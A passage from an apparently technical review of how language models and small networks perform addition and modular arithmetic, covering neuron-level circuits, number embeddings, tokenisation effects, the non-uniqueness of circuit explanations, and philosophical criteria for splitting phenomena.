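The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution, but these tests left the other layers intact. Accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons, so the model must have other sources of information about the answer.

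The neurons fall into groups by period. Those that respond with a period of 5, for example, also write to the circle with period 5, and their combined outputs point roughly to the right position on it. Two neurons respond to whether the total is odd or even. Removing only these two in month questions shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours.

These neurons may also help explain how the model combines two numbers, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. Each neuron in Llama's gated MLPs multiplies two values. For 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task, one value depended mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. In one of these neurons, the first value was high when the starting hour was a multiple of 5, and the second was high when the number of hours to add was one more than a multiple of 5.

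The Clock's angle-addition identities include products of this kind, but the researchers did not show that the products combine as the identities require. In ordinary sums, all 28 neurons used both numbers for both values.

### From 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model turns a total into a month, although many of its errors seem to arise at this step. The model answered every month question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 68.1 per cent for totals from 13 to 24 and 30.8 per cent for totals from 25 to 36. A model that only rotated around a circle of months should be no less accurate when the total passes December.

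However, not every model has this difficulty on every prompt. Llama-3-8B got all but one of Engels and colleagues' 144 month questions right, although 78 of them pass December. Llama-3-8B is an earlier model and was given a different prompt, and Engels and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct month had a higher logit than each of the other eleven. The errors are therefore weaker evidence against rotation than the patching is.

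The model also doesn't seem to have a general procedure for taking remainders. When Feucht and colleagues asked it directly for (a + b) mod k, it did poorly for most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24, even when the totals were no larger than in the calendar questions. A learned table that matches totals to months would explain both this failure and the errors on large totals. People seldom write about the month twenty months after October, so the model would have had little chance to learn the entries for large totals.

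Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained the model further on month questions with totals up to 24 to see what changed as it improved. Its accuracy on totals up to 96 rose from 36.3 to 71.9 per cent. The fit (R²) of the base-10 waves improved by an average of 0.23, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. If the model had learned to rotate on a circle of twelve, a wave with period 12 should have become cleaner instead.

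The researchers reached about the same accuracy, 73.3 per cent, by training the model only to have cleaner base-10 waves for the two inputs, without training it on its answers. Copying just the cleaner waves into the original model raised accuracy only to 37.3 per cent, so training must have changed something else too, possibly how the model converts totals into months.

### One circuit for numbers and variables

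In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied how one circuit can come to serve several tasks. They trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 59, where either number in a sum could be a variable. In a typical problem, c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, and the network has to find b + 19, which is 36. They left about 30 per cent of the pairs of numbers out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. The trained network solved 99.4 per cent of the problems that used these missing pairs.

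In this network, attention finds the numbers and an MLP adds them. The first attention layer marks each assigned number with its letter. The second brings the numbers to be added to the final position, whether the sum contains letters or the numbers themselves. The MLP receives almost the same vector in both cases, and its neurons respond to the sum of two waves, like the simple neurons of McCracken and colleagues. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the path from the two numbers through the MLP to the output, it gave the right answer for 99.94 per cent of all pairs.

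The network learned to add plain numbers first. Its accuracy on sums with variables then jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when attention began to retrieve the right numbers for the existing adding circuit. Larger models could plausibly come to share a circuit in the same way, since once a model can add, it may be easier to learn to supply that circuit with new inputs than to build another. But Exoo and colleagues removed the MLP from the first layer, which left less room for separate adding circuits. Llama-3.1-8B has an MLP in each of its 32 layers, so sharing there is more surprising.

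### How the tasks divide

In Llama-3.1-8B, answering a month question involves at least a sum and a lookup that turns the total into a month, and the lookup can fail even when the sum is right. The sum belongs with ordinary arithmetic because it uses many of the same neurons and produces totals that researchers can move between the tasks. The lookup depends on the task. A total of 14 means February in a month question and 14:00 in an hour question, while 6 + 8 needs no lookup.

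"Modular addition" also covers more than one mechanism. Month questions fit the same mathematical definition as the sums that Nanda and colleagues' network learned, but that network gets the remainder automatically by rotating, whereas Llama needs a further step after the addition. Someone who grouped the tasks by that definition would have looked for a circle of twelve in layer 18 and missed the mechanism Llama uses.

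Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one last-digit feature for both sums and journal dates, which suggests that such sharing is not unique to Llama. But the evidence for a single addition mechanism across months, weekdays and hours comes from one model and from questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions such as "What month is four months before July?" or questions about how many months separate July from September. If the model answers those with different circuits, calendar reasoning will have to be split into more mechanisms.

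## How tokenisation and training change the addition that is learned

The waves that Feucht and colleagues used to steer Llama-3.1-8B had periods of 2, 5 and 10, and a few longer ones. GPT-2-XL and GPT-J have waves with the same short periods, although different organisations trained the three models. In *Convergent Evolution* (April 2026), Mikhail Belkin and the four researchers who had studied GPT-2-XL examined how widespread such waves are and whether a network that has them can use them to find remainders. They also trained networks only on addition, and the results depended on how they split the numbers into tokens.

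### Spikes in models and in raw text

The researchers took each model's embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on, in order, and calculated how much they varied at each frequency. In every model they examined, the embeddings varied especially strongly at periods 2, 5 and 10. The models included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the much simpler word embeddings GloVe and FastText.

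The same spikes appeared without a model, when the researchers counted how often each number token occurs in text. People write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 51 and 203, so the counts rise and fall with the last digit. An embedding that recorded only how common each number is would also have the spikes. According to *FoNE*, by Zhou, Fu and colleagues, number embeddings mainly reflect how often each number occurs.

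This weakens one argument that language models all represent numbers in the same way. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all the models they compared. But they chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, and the models could have inherited those frequencies from similar text. Their probes are better evidence, because in most layers they tested, a probe designed to read numbers as waves identified more than 90 per cent of them correctly.

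At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, is an exception. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any wave pattern in its embeddings, yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, compared with 0.24 per cent for Llama 3 8B. *Convergent Evolution* did not cover OLMo 2 32B, and Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters.

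### Why a spike may not reveal the last digit

To read a number's last digit from its embedding, a network needs numbers ending in 7 to be close together and far from those ending in 8. More generally, the groups' average positions must be far apart compared with the spread within each group. *Convergent Evolution* uses "geometric convergence" for models that meet this condition well enough for a linear classifier to sort numbers by remainder, and "spectral convergence" for the weaker condition of sharing the spikes.

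The researchers proved that a linear classifier cannot beat guessing if the embeddings have no strength at all at the relevant period. But they also proved that the strength can be as large as one likes while the classifier still does almost no better than guessing. Their proof writes each number as n = r + mT, where T is the period and r is the remainder. For T = 10, r is the last digit and m is the rest of the number, so 37 has r = 7 and m = 3. Each number then gets a position on a line:

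position = A × r + B × m

Suppose A is 5 and the numbers run from 0 to 999:

| Number | r | m | Position if B = 0.03 | Position if B = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 5.03 | 36 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 35.03 | 66 |
| 997 | 7 | 99 | 37.97 | 3,104 |

With the small B, the numbers ending in 7 all lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40. With the large B, the numbers ending in 7 are spread over almost the whole line and mixed with the others. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten stretches and assign a digit to each, so it gets about 11 per cent right.

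The strength at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on the groups' averages, which stay 5 apart. The variance of those averages is about 206 either way, while the variance within each group grows from 0.75 to about 800,000. Because a spectrum pools all 1,000 numbers, it can show a regular pattern that is too faint to identify any single number.

The example has two limits. First, it works only because r and m share a direction. An embedding with many entries could keep them apart, and a classifier could then ignore m. Second, the theorem is about the strength at period 10, not how far the spike stands out. The power at period 10 is nearly 3 million times that at neighbouring frequencies with the small B, but only about 2.6 times with the large B. Whether prominent spikes can mislead in practice therefore has to be tested on trained networks.

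### Four networks trained on the same text

The researchers trained networks of roughly 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They measured how well a linear classifier could read remainders from the embeddings using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Guessing gives 0 and a perfect classifier gives 100 per cent. For period 10, a κ of 85.4 means that the classifier got about 87 per cent of last digits right. The researchers also compared two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, which are rules for adjusting the weights during training:

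| Network | κ for period 10 with Muon | κ for period 10 with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | near 0 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. The LSTM, a recurrent design from the 1990s, had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, but its last digits were unreadable. Making it shallower did not help. Giving it a residual stream like the transformer's raised its κ to 39.

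The spikes also survived when the researchers removed information from the transformer's training text, while κ fell:

| Change to the training | κ for period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| Let the network see at most 8 numbers together | 77.2 |
| Let it see only 64 tokens at a time | 72.0 |
| Let it see only one number at a time | 45.0 |
| Let it see only two tokens at a time | 40.6 |
| Replace the numbers with a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
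| Replace each number at random, keeping overall frequencies | chance |

The last change preserves only how often each number appears. That was enough to produce the spikes but not the remainders, which the network evidently learned from several sources, including the words around a number and other numbers nearby.

Embeddings can contain information even when κ is low. The unaltered transformer had a κ of 85.4 for period 10 but only 63.5 for period 5, which corresponds to 71 per cent accuracy. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5, so the embeddings contained the remainder in a form that a linear classifier could not fully use. A later layer might still extract it.

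The gap between spikes and remainders also seems to matter less in finished language models than in these experiments. In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, κ was above 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10. The models differed more on other remainders. For division by 7, Llama-3-8B was at chance and DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4, even though the models share the same spikes.

### Sums with one token and sums with several

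Readable remainders can also come from sources other than text. The researchers trained transformers of the same size from random starting weights on sums alone. One set learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. The other learned only sums in which both numbers and the answer were below 1,000, so each was a single token. The researchers used both optimisers, with two random seeds for each.

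In the longer sums, each token of the answer is a remainder. For example, 258,617 + 141,905 = 400,522. The last tokens of the two numbers are 617 and 905, which add up to 1,522. The answer's last token is 522, and the network must carry a 1 to the token before it, where 258 + 141 + 1 = 400. In general:

answer token = (token of a + token of b + carry) mod 1000

The network therefore has to learn modular addition, although this was not the assigned task. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit addition modulo 1,000 exactly because those numbers all divide 1,000. These transformers also used the same matrix to read tokens and to score possible answers, so training them to produce the right remainder directly shaped the embeddings.

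The shorter sums never reach 1,000, so nothing wraps round. They are equally correct modulo 1,000 or any larger number, so the training data don't favour one circle over another, or using a circle at all.

| | Up to nine digits | Up to three digits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per number | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Spikes | periods 2, 5 and 10 | vary with optimiser and seed |
| κ for periods 2, 5 and 10 | nearly perfect | near chance |
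| Last digits a circular probe read correctly | 84% | 11% |

On the single-token sums, Muon produced spikes at periods unrelated to the last digit. With AdamW, one network grokked after 1.5 to 2 billion training tokens, while the other never fully learned even its training sums. The network that grokked had no readable remainders in its embeddings, so it must have used another strategy or computed the remainders in later layers. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimiser generally affects what kind of solution a network finds as well as how fast. But two seeds per optimiser are too few to separate the optimiser's effect from chance.

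The two sets of sums differed in more than tokenisation. There are only about 500,000 single-token sums, and the networks saw each one roughly 1,000 times. The researchers therefore also trained networks on six-digit sums with two tokenisers. The spikes and readable remainders appeared with three-digit tokens but not when most numbers were single tokens. This is the best evidence that tokenisation matters, although a network with a vocabulary of about a million numbers also sees each token far less often during training.

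Experiments with other number bases support part of the explanation. Networks trained on six-digit sums in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, but those trained in base 16 learned no readable remainders. The researchers attribute this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 15 is 3 × 5 while 16 is not a product of smaller coprime numbers. But answer tokens in base 16 are remainders too, so wrapping round is evidently not enough to produce the remainders the researchers tested for.

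The single-token result also helps explain an earlier finding. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with random starting weights on the sums they used for GPT-2-XL. It learned no short waves and was less accurate, but it added perfectly when they gave it embeddings from a pretrained model. Every number in those sums was a single token, so training may not have pushed the network to develop the short waves that the pretrained embeddings already contained.

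### Where the cuts fall

The formula for answer tokens assumes that every number is cut at the same place values, as it is when the tokeniser groups digits from the right, the way people place commas. But Llama 3.1 groups them from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), and so does GPT-4o, according to *TokEval* (2026). In 12,345 + 678 = 13,023, Llama splits the first number into 123 and 45, and the answer into 130 and 23. The last answer token is now the sum modulo 100, so the network must add 45 to the last two digits of the token 678. Periods 2, 5 and 10 still divide the modulus, but the network also has to work out which digits have the same place value.

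Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, showed that the direction in which a tokeniser groups digits affects accuracy. They put commas into the numbers they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which forced the tokenisers to group digits from the right, and the models became much better at the same sums. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites this result as the reason Trinity Large's tokeniser groups digits from the right.

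### What the network must produce at once

Tokenisation affects both the numbers a network reads and the answer it has to produce. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the two. They trained four-layer transformers on three-digit sums, giving the numbers either as single tokens or digit by digit, and did the same independently for the answers. They reversed the digits so that the units came first, as in written addition. Then they used probes to see which digits of the answer were readable at the equals sign, before the network had produced any of it:

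| Numbers given as | Answer produced as | Accuracy | Readable digits of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | Units |
| Single tokens | Digits | 98.6% | Units |
| Digits | Single token | 98.9% | All three |
| Single tokens | Single token | 85.3% | All three |

Which digits could be read from the networks depended entirely on the form of the answer. Training does not reward a network that produces one digit at a time for computing the next digit early, and these networks did not do so.

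Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the form of the answer also determines performance. Their training curves support this, but the accuracies in the table, which come from the best saved copies of each network, support it less clearly. The form of the input mattered too, since giving the numbers as digits raised accuracy from 85.3 to 98.9 per cent when the answer was a single token.

Baeumel and colleagues' earlier work on digit circuits found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B, a full-sized language model that writes numbers one digit at a time from the left. When it was about to write the hundreds digit of a sum, 70 to 90 per cent of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers were sensitive to the hundreds. Some neurons, mostly in four layers, were sensitive to the tens, perhaps to check for a carry. None passed the threshold for the units. Llama-3-8B, which has to produce all three digits at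 once, had neurons for each of them.

"347 + 231" is therefore a different task for the two models. Gemma first has to predict only the 5, while Llama has to predict 578 all at once. Zhong and colleagues had shown that attention and width can change how a network performs a fixed task, but tokenisation changes part of the task itself. The circuits in Llama and Gemma may differ because of that change, rather than because the models solve the same problem in different ways.

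*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen and the early Llama models among those that split numbers into single digits, and newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models among those with tokens of up to three digits. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 69 per cent compared models that tokenise numbers differently and did not report the difference.

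## Whether the splits come from the networks or from the methods

Tokenisation and training can explain why two networks add differently, but they can't explain why the same network fits different descriptions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix in GPT-J, while Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in the same model. In Zhong and colleagues' Model B, the logits match the Clock algorithm, but the activations contain the disc expected of the Pizza algorithm. Such a network may contain several mechanisms, or one mechanism that fits several descriptions. Recent studies, mostly of tasks other than addition, have examined how well the field's usual tests distinguish these possibilities.

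### Many explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to explanations of neural networks. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

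They ran each circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 circuits got every answer right. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. On average, about 536 complete sets of labels worked for each circuit, for a total of 45,543.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs are a and b, and the network computes

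h₁ = 2a + b and h₂ = a + 2b

u₁ = h₁ + h₂ and u₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3)

output = u₁ − 2u₂

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | u₁ | u₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

An output of 3 stands for 1, so the network computes XOR. To label h₁ with a gate, a researcher chooses a cut-off and counts every value above it as 1. With a cut-off between 0 and 1, h₁ computes "a or b". With a cut-off between 2 and 3, it computes "a and b", and with one in the middle it simply copies a. The same choice exists for h₂, and three combinations work:

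| h₁ | h₂ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a OR b | a AND b | copies h₁ | copies h₂ |
| a AND b | a OR b | copies h₂ | copies h₁ |
| copies a | copies b | h₁ OR h₂ | h₁ AND h₂ |

In every row, the output is "u₁ and not u₂". The rows contradict each other about what h₁ does and which layer computes the gates, but they all fit every activation.

Swapping activations between inputs is a stricter test, and it rules out all three rows. For example, if a researcher runs the network on 1 and 1 but gives h₁ its value for 0 and 0, the output changes from 0 to 3. The output would have stayed at 0 if h₁ computed OR and h₂ computed AND.

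In the trained network, however, even swapping left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 ways of building XOR from simple gates and tested two of them. For both, they found groups of neurons that responded to swaps exactly as they would if the network computed XOR that way, with 159 such matches in all. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network to compute several functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

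These counts probably overstate the problem for addition. XOR has only four possible inputs and two possible answers, so a wrong description can easily fit by luck. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 input pairs and 59 possible answers, and researchers compare their formulas with every logit.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

The problem also arises in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 performs indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuits consisted of edges, the connections that carry output from one attention head or MLP to another.

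The researchers found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Circuit A had 1,158 edges and circuit B had 1,289. Each always preferred the right name when the researchers set every other edge to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, about twice the number expected for two random sets of those sizes.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model at the same time. But removing circuit A reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 93 per cent of circuit B's edges remained. Circuit B can evidently do the task when nearly everything else is switched off, but this doesn't show that it works independently in normal use.

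The results also depended on what the researchers required of a circuit, with stricter requirements leaving less room for alternatives. With another search method, the overlap between circuits (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit) was as low as 6 per cent when the circuits only had to choose the right name. It was at least 34 per cent when they had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token.

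Whether a part seemed necessary depended on how the researchers defined the task. When they excluded three edges, their search could not find a good circuit for the whole task. But when they divided the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, the search found a good circuit for each group without those edges.

A researcher comparing two kinds of addition could also find one shared mechanism or two separate ones depending on the size of the parts they study. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers were similar from one example to the next, but removing the circuit for one task damaged an unrelated task about as much as the original task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

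### Phantom specialization

Circuits may also differ because researchers used different inputs to find them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model saw five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and had to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency ranges, from rarer to more common, or from a mixture. The researchers looked for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, removing an edge if doing so barely changed the output. They used three sets of prompts for each of the five word sources and obtained 75 circuits.

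In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency, although the circuits appeared to specialise in rarer or more common words. Circuits from different frequency ranges overlapped by only 37 per cent on average, but the figure for circuits from the same range was hardly higher, at 39 per cent.

To see whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as in their own. They also swapped internal states between prompts from different frequency ranges. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94 per cent of the time. The researchers use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that differ in structure without a matching difference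 in function.

The complete circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words got 92.1 per cent of prompts with more common words right, but accuracy in the reverse test was only 71.7 per cent. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are", the condition-specific edges again helped almost equally across conditions, but the difference in circuit size did not recur.

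The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real split. They trained small transformers on a task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from a memorised table". In six of these networks, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention and recalling the table depended on the MLPs. The edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

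### Circuits that were not interchangeable

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analysis instead of the words and reached a different conclusion. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of search objectives, ablations, altered prompts, evaluation metrics, size thresholds, prompt formats and random seeds on GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 per cent.

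Mahale's program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late layers.

Mahale then checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3 per cent of examples, but Cohen's kappa was 0.015, barely above chance. Mahale presents this as evidence against phantom specialization, since interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples.

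One reason for the low figure is that many of the circuits barely worked. A third of them had only 10 edges, and circuits of that size scored the right name above the wrong one about 51 per cent of the time. That is close to guessing, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy in all but the smallest model.

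However, kappa remained below 0.05 even for large circuits with an accuracy of about 95 per cent. At that level, kappa mainly reflects whether two circuits make the same few mistakes. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in their four larger models agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples, which sounds high. But if two circuits are each right 88 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on

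0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79 per cent

of examples. At an accuracy of 96 per cent, they will agree on 92 per cent. These are close to the two ends of the reported range, and the circuits' average accuracies were between 88 and 96 per cent. The interchangeable circuits may therefore have made largely unrelated mistakes too. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because one mainly compares average accuracy and the other compares individual answers.

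The studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed. In Mahale's data, fixing the random seed, which selects the prompts, reduced the rate of conflicting statements by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the evaluation metric reduced it by 13.8. Circuits may be fairly stable when the inputs change but much less stable when the method changes.

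The models and tasks also differ, so the papers do not show how much each factor contributes. Mahale planned to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160M, one of the models in the other study, but had not yet done so. For now, the swaps between prompts are the best evidence that the Pythia models use one mechanism for all the frequency ranges, because their results do not depend on which circuit a search finds.

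### How many neurons are enough

Yavuz (2026) asked a similar question about individual neurons in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar to Simba. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it.

Yavuz used three smaller models and questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then the killer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a second question, which asked only about the main character. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the answer to the second question, such as Simba instead of Scar. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group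 of 12 neurons.

Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This was more common when the right answer's logit had a small lead, occurring in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead of less than 4 and in 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

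Separate subsets of neurons can each suffice without being separate mechanisms. In these models, the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons can overturn it, and the 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven overlap, even though each neuron does the same thing as before. Networks that add by pooling many similar neurons could show the same pattern, so counting sufficient circuits could count one algorithm several times.

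Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why the type of ablation matters. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model's performance depended on the neurons, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular city. Likewise, a neuron that seems important for one sum may be needed for every sum.

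### Five tests for a claimed split

These studies suggest five tests for the claim that networks add in more than one way. The claim is stronger if the split still appears with a different method, different inputs and a different kind of ablation. If the supposed mechanisms are in the same network, researchers should be able to disrupt one without disrupting the other, as in the networks trained to copy or use a table. The mechanisms should also produce different errors, because two descriptions of one mechanism should predict the same errors.

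| Test | Clock and Pizza | Paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Another method | Done, with conflicting results | Not done |
| Another set of inputs | Done | Partly done |
| Another kind of ablation | Not done | Partly done |
| Separate responses to intervention | Not done | Done for one sum |
| Different errors | Done for one network of each type | Partly done |

Other methods support the Pizza more than the Clock. Zhong and colleagues ran every pair of numbers through Model A's MLP and showed that it doubles angles, but they didn't work out how the neurons do it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* later used the weights of similar networks to explain the doubling, which supports the Pizza.

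The evidence for a separate Clock is weaker. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues added up the activity of Model B's neurons at one frequency and found that the total was highest when the two numbers were close together on the circle, as in Model A. McCracken and colleagues found the same approximate cosets in a Clock's output as in a Pizza's. But Zhong and colleagues measured different stages of the computation, so both sets of results may be right.

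The choice of inputs is less of a problem because researchers can test every sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured gradient symmetricity on every sum, and the average difference between constant and ordinary attention remained.

In their main intervention, Zhong and colleagues deleted all but one circle from the embeddings. Replacing the deleted circles with their averages would be nearly the same test, since the average position on a circle is its centre. Swapping in positions from another sum would be a different test, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not try it and compared activations instead. The test for separate responses applies only to a network that contains both algorithms, such as the hybrids Zhong and colleagues suspected. To confirm a hybrid, researchers would have to find a network in which one circle, when isolated, fails on numbers nearly opposite each other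 on the circle and another does not.

The errors are the best evidence for the split. With one circle left, only Model A's errors depended on the difference between the two numbers. But the experiment compared one network of each type, and the intact networks made no errors. Repeating it on hundreds of networks would show whether their errors fall into two groups or vary gradually with the neurons' phases.

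For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the evidence that size and last digit have separate paths comes from one method, the transcoder. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot check it with another. The transcoder tends to break up circles, which casts more doubt on the lookup tables than on the division between size and last digit. That division also appears in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, although the helix does not show that the two follow separate paths.

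Ameisen and colleagues ran their suppression experiments only on 36 + 59. They could test their labels for the last-digit features by suppressing the same features on 46 + 29, which has the same last digits, and on 41 + 23, which does not. If the labels are right, only the answer to 46 + 29 should change.

Those experiments set features to negative values. In the journal example, Lindsey and colleagues also replaced one last-digit feature with another. This second kind of intervention was useful, but it tested what the feature does, not whether size and last digit are separate. The problem Yavuz found with nearly constant neurons is less of a concern here, because these features are active on some sums and not on others.

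For 36 + 59, the researchers could disrupt the last-digit and size features separately. This is evidence for two paths, but not for dividing the size path into low and moderate precision.

The errors support the same conclusion, since suppressing a last-digit feature left the tens digit right. The intact model made no errors on two-digit sums, but longer sums might produce some. A fault in the size path should give answers that are off by a multiple of 10, while a fault in the last-digit path should give close answers that end in the wrong digit. If the paths are separate, some sums should reliably produce one kind of error without the other.

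## When addition should count as one phenomenon or several

Researchers who confirm that two networks add by different mechanisms still have to decide whether the networks do two different things or the same thing in two ways. Petrol and electric cars both drive, even though their engines are very different. But a doctor who finds that two patients have a fever for different reasons may have to treat them for different diseases. Philosophers of science have proposed criteria for such decisions, mostly using examples from biology and neuroscience, and these criteria lead to different conclusions about some cases of addition.

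### Describing what needs explaining

Craver and Darden, two philosophers of biology, divide the description of a phenomenon into features, which are what happens, and conditions, which bring it about or prevent it. *Recharacterizing scientific phenomena* (Colaço, 2020) adopts the same division. For a network that adds modulo 59, the feature is that the remainder of a + b gets the highest logit, and the condition that brings this about is an input of two numbers from 0 to 58. Damage to the embeddings might prevent it. The description does not mention circles or neurons, because those belong to the explanation.

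Researchers can mistakenly lump several phenomena together or split one into several. Either error affects the rest of the inquiry, which is why Craver, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), regards a correct and complete description of the phenomenon as a crucial step towards an acceptable explanation.

Researchers begin looking for a mechanism with a description of the phenomenon, and what they find can change their view of what needed explaining. Bechtel and Richardson call this reconstituting the phenomenon in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Kronfeldner's *Reconstituting phenomena* (2015) distinguishes moving down to the parts of the original phenomenon from moving up to a more abstract description. In their work on Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues moved down by dividing the task of answering a month question into a sum and a conversion, and up by grouping that sum with the sums in questions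 about weekdays and hours.

### How neuroscientists divided memory

The standard example of splitting comes from research on memory. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described H.M., a patient whose surgeons had removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to control severe epilepsy. He could still read, write and remember much of his childhood. He could no longer retain new facts or events, which depend on declarative memory, the kind a person can state. But he could still learn new skills, which depend on procedural memory, the kind a person shows by doing something.

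Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, sets out the argument that many neuroscientists draw from such cases. It uses the term "realiser" for whatever produces a phenomenon, such as a mechanism in the brain:

1. Damage can disrupt declarative and procedural memory independently.
2. If damage can disrupt two phenomena independently, they have different realisers.
3. Each instance of a natural kind has only one realiser.
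4. So declarative and procedural memory are two kinds of memory.

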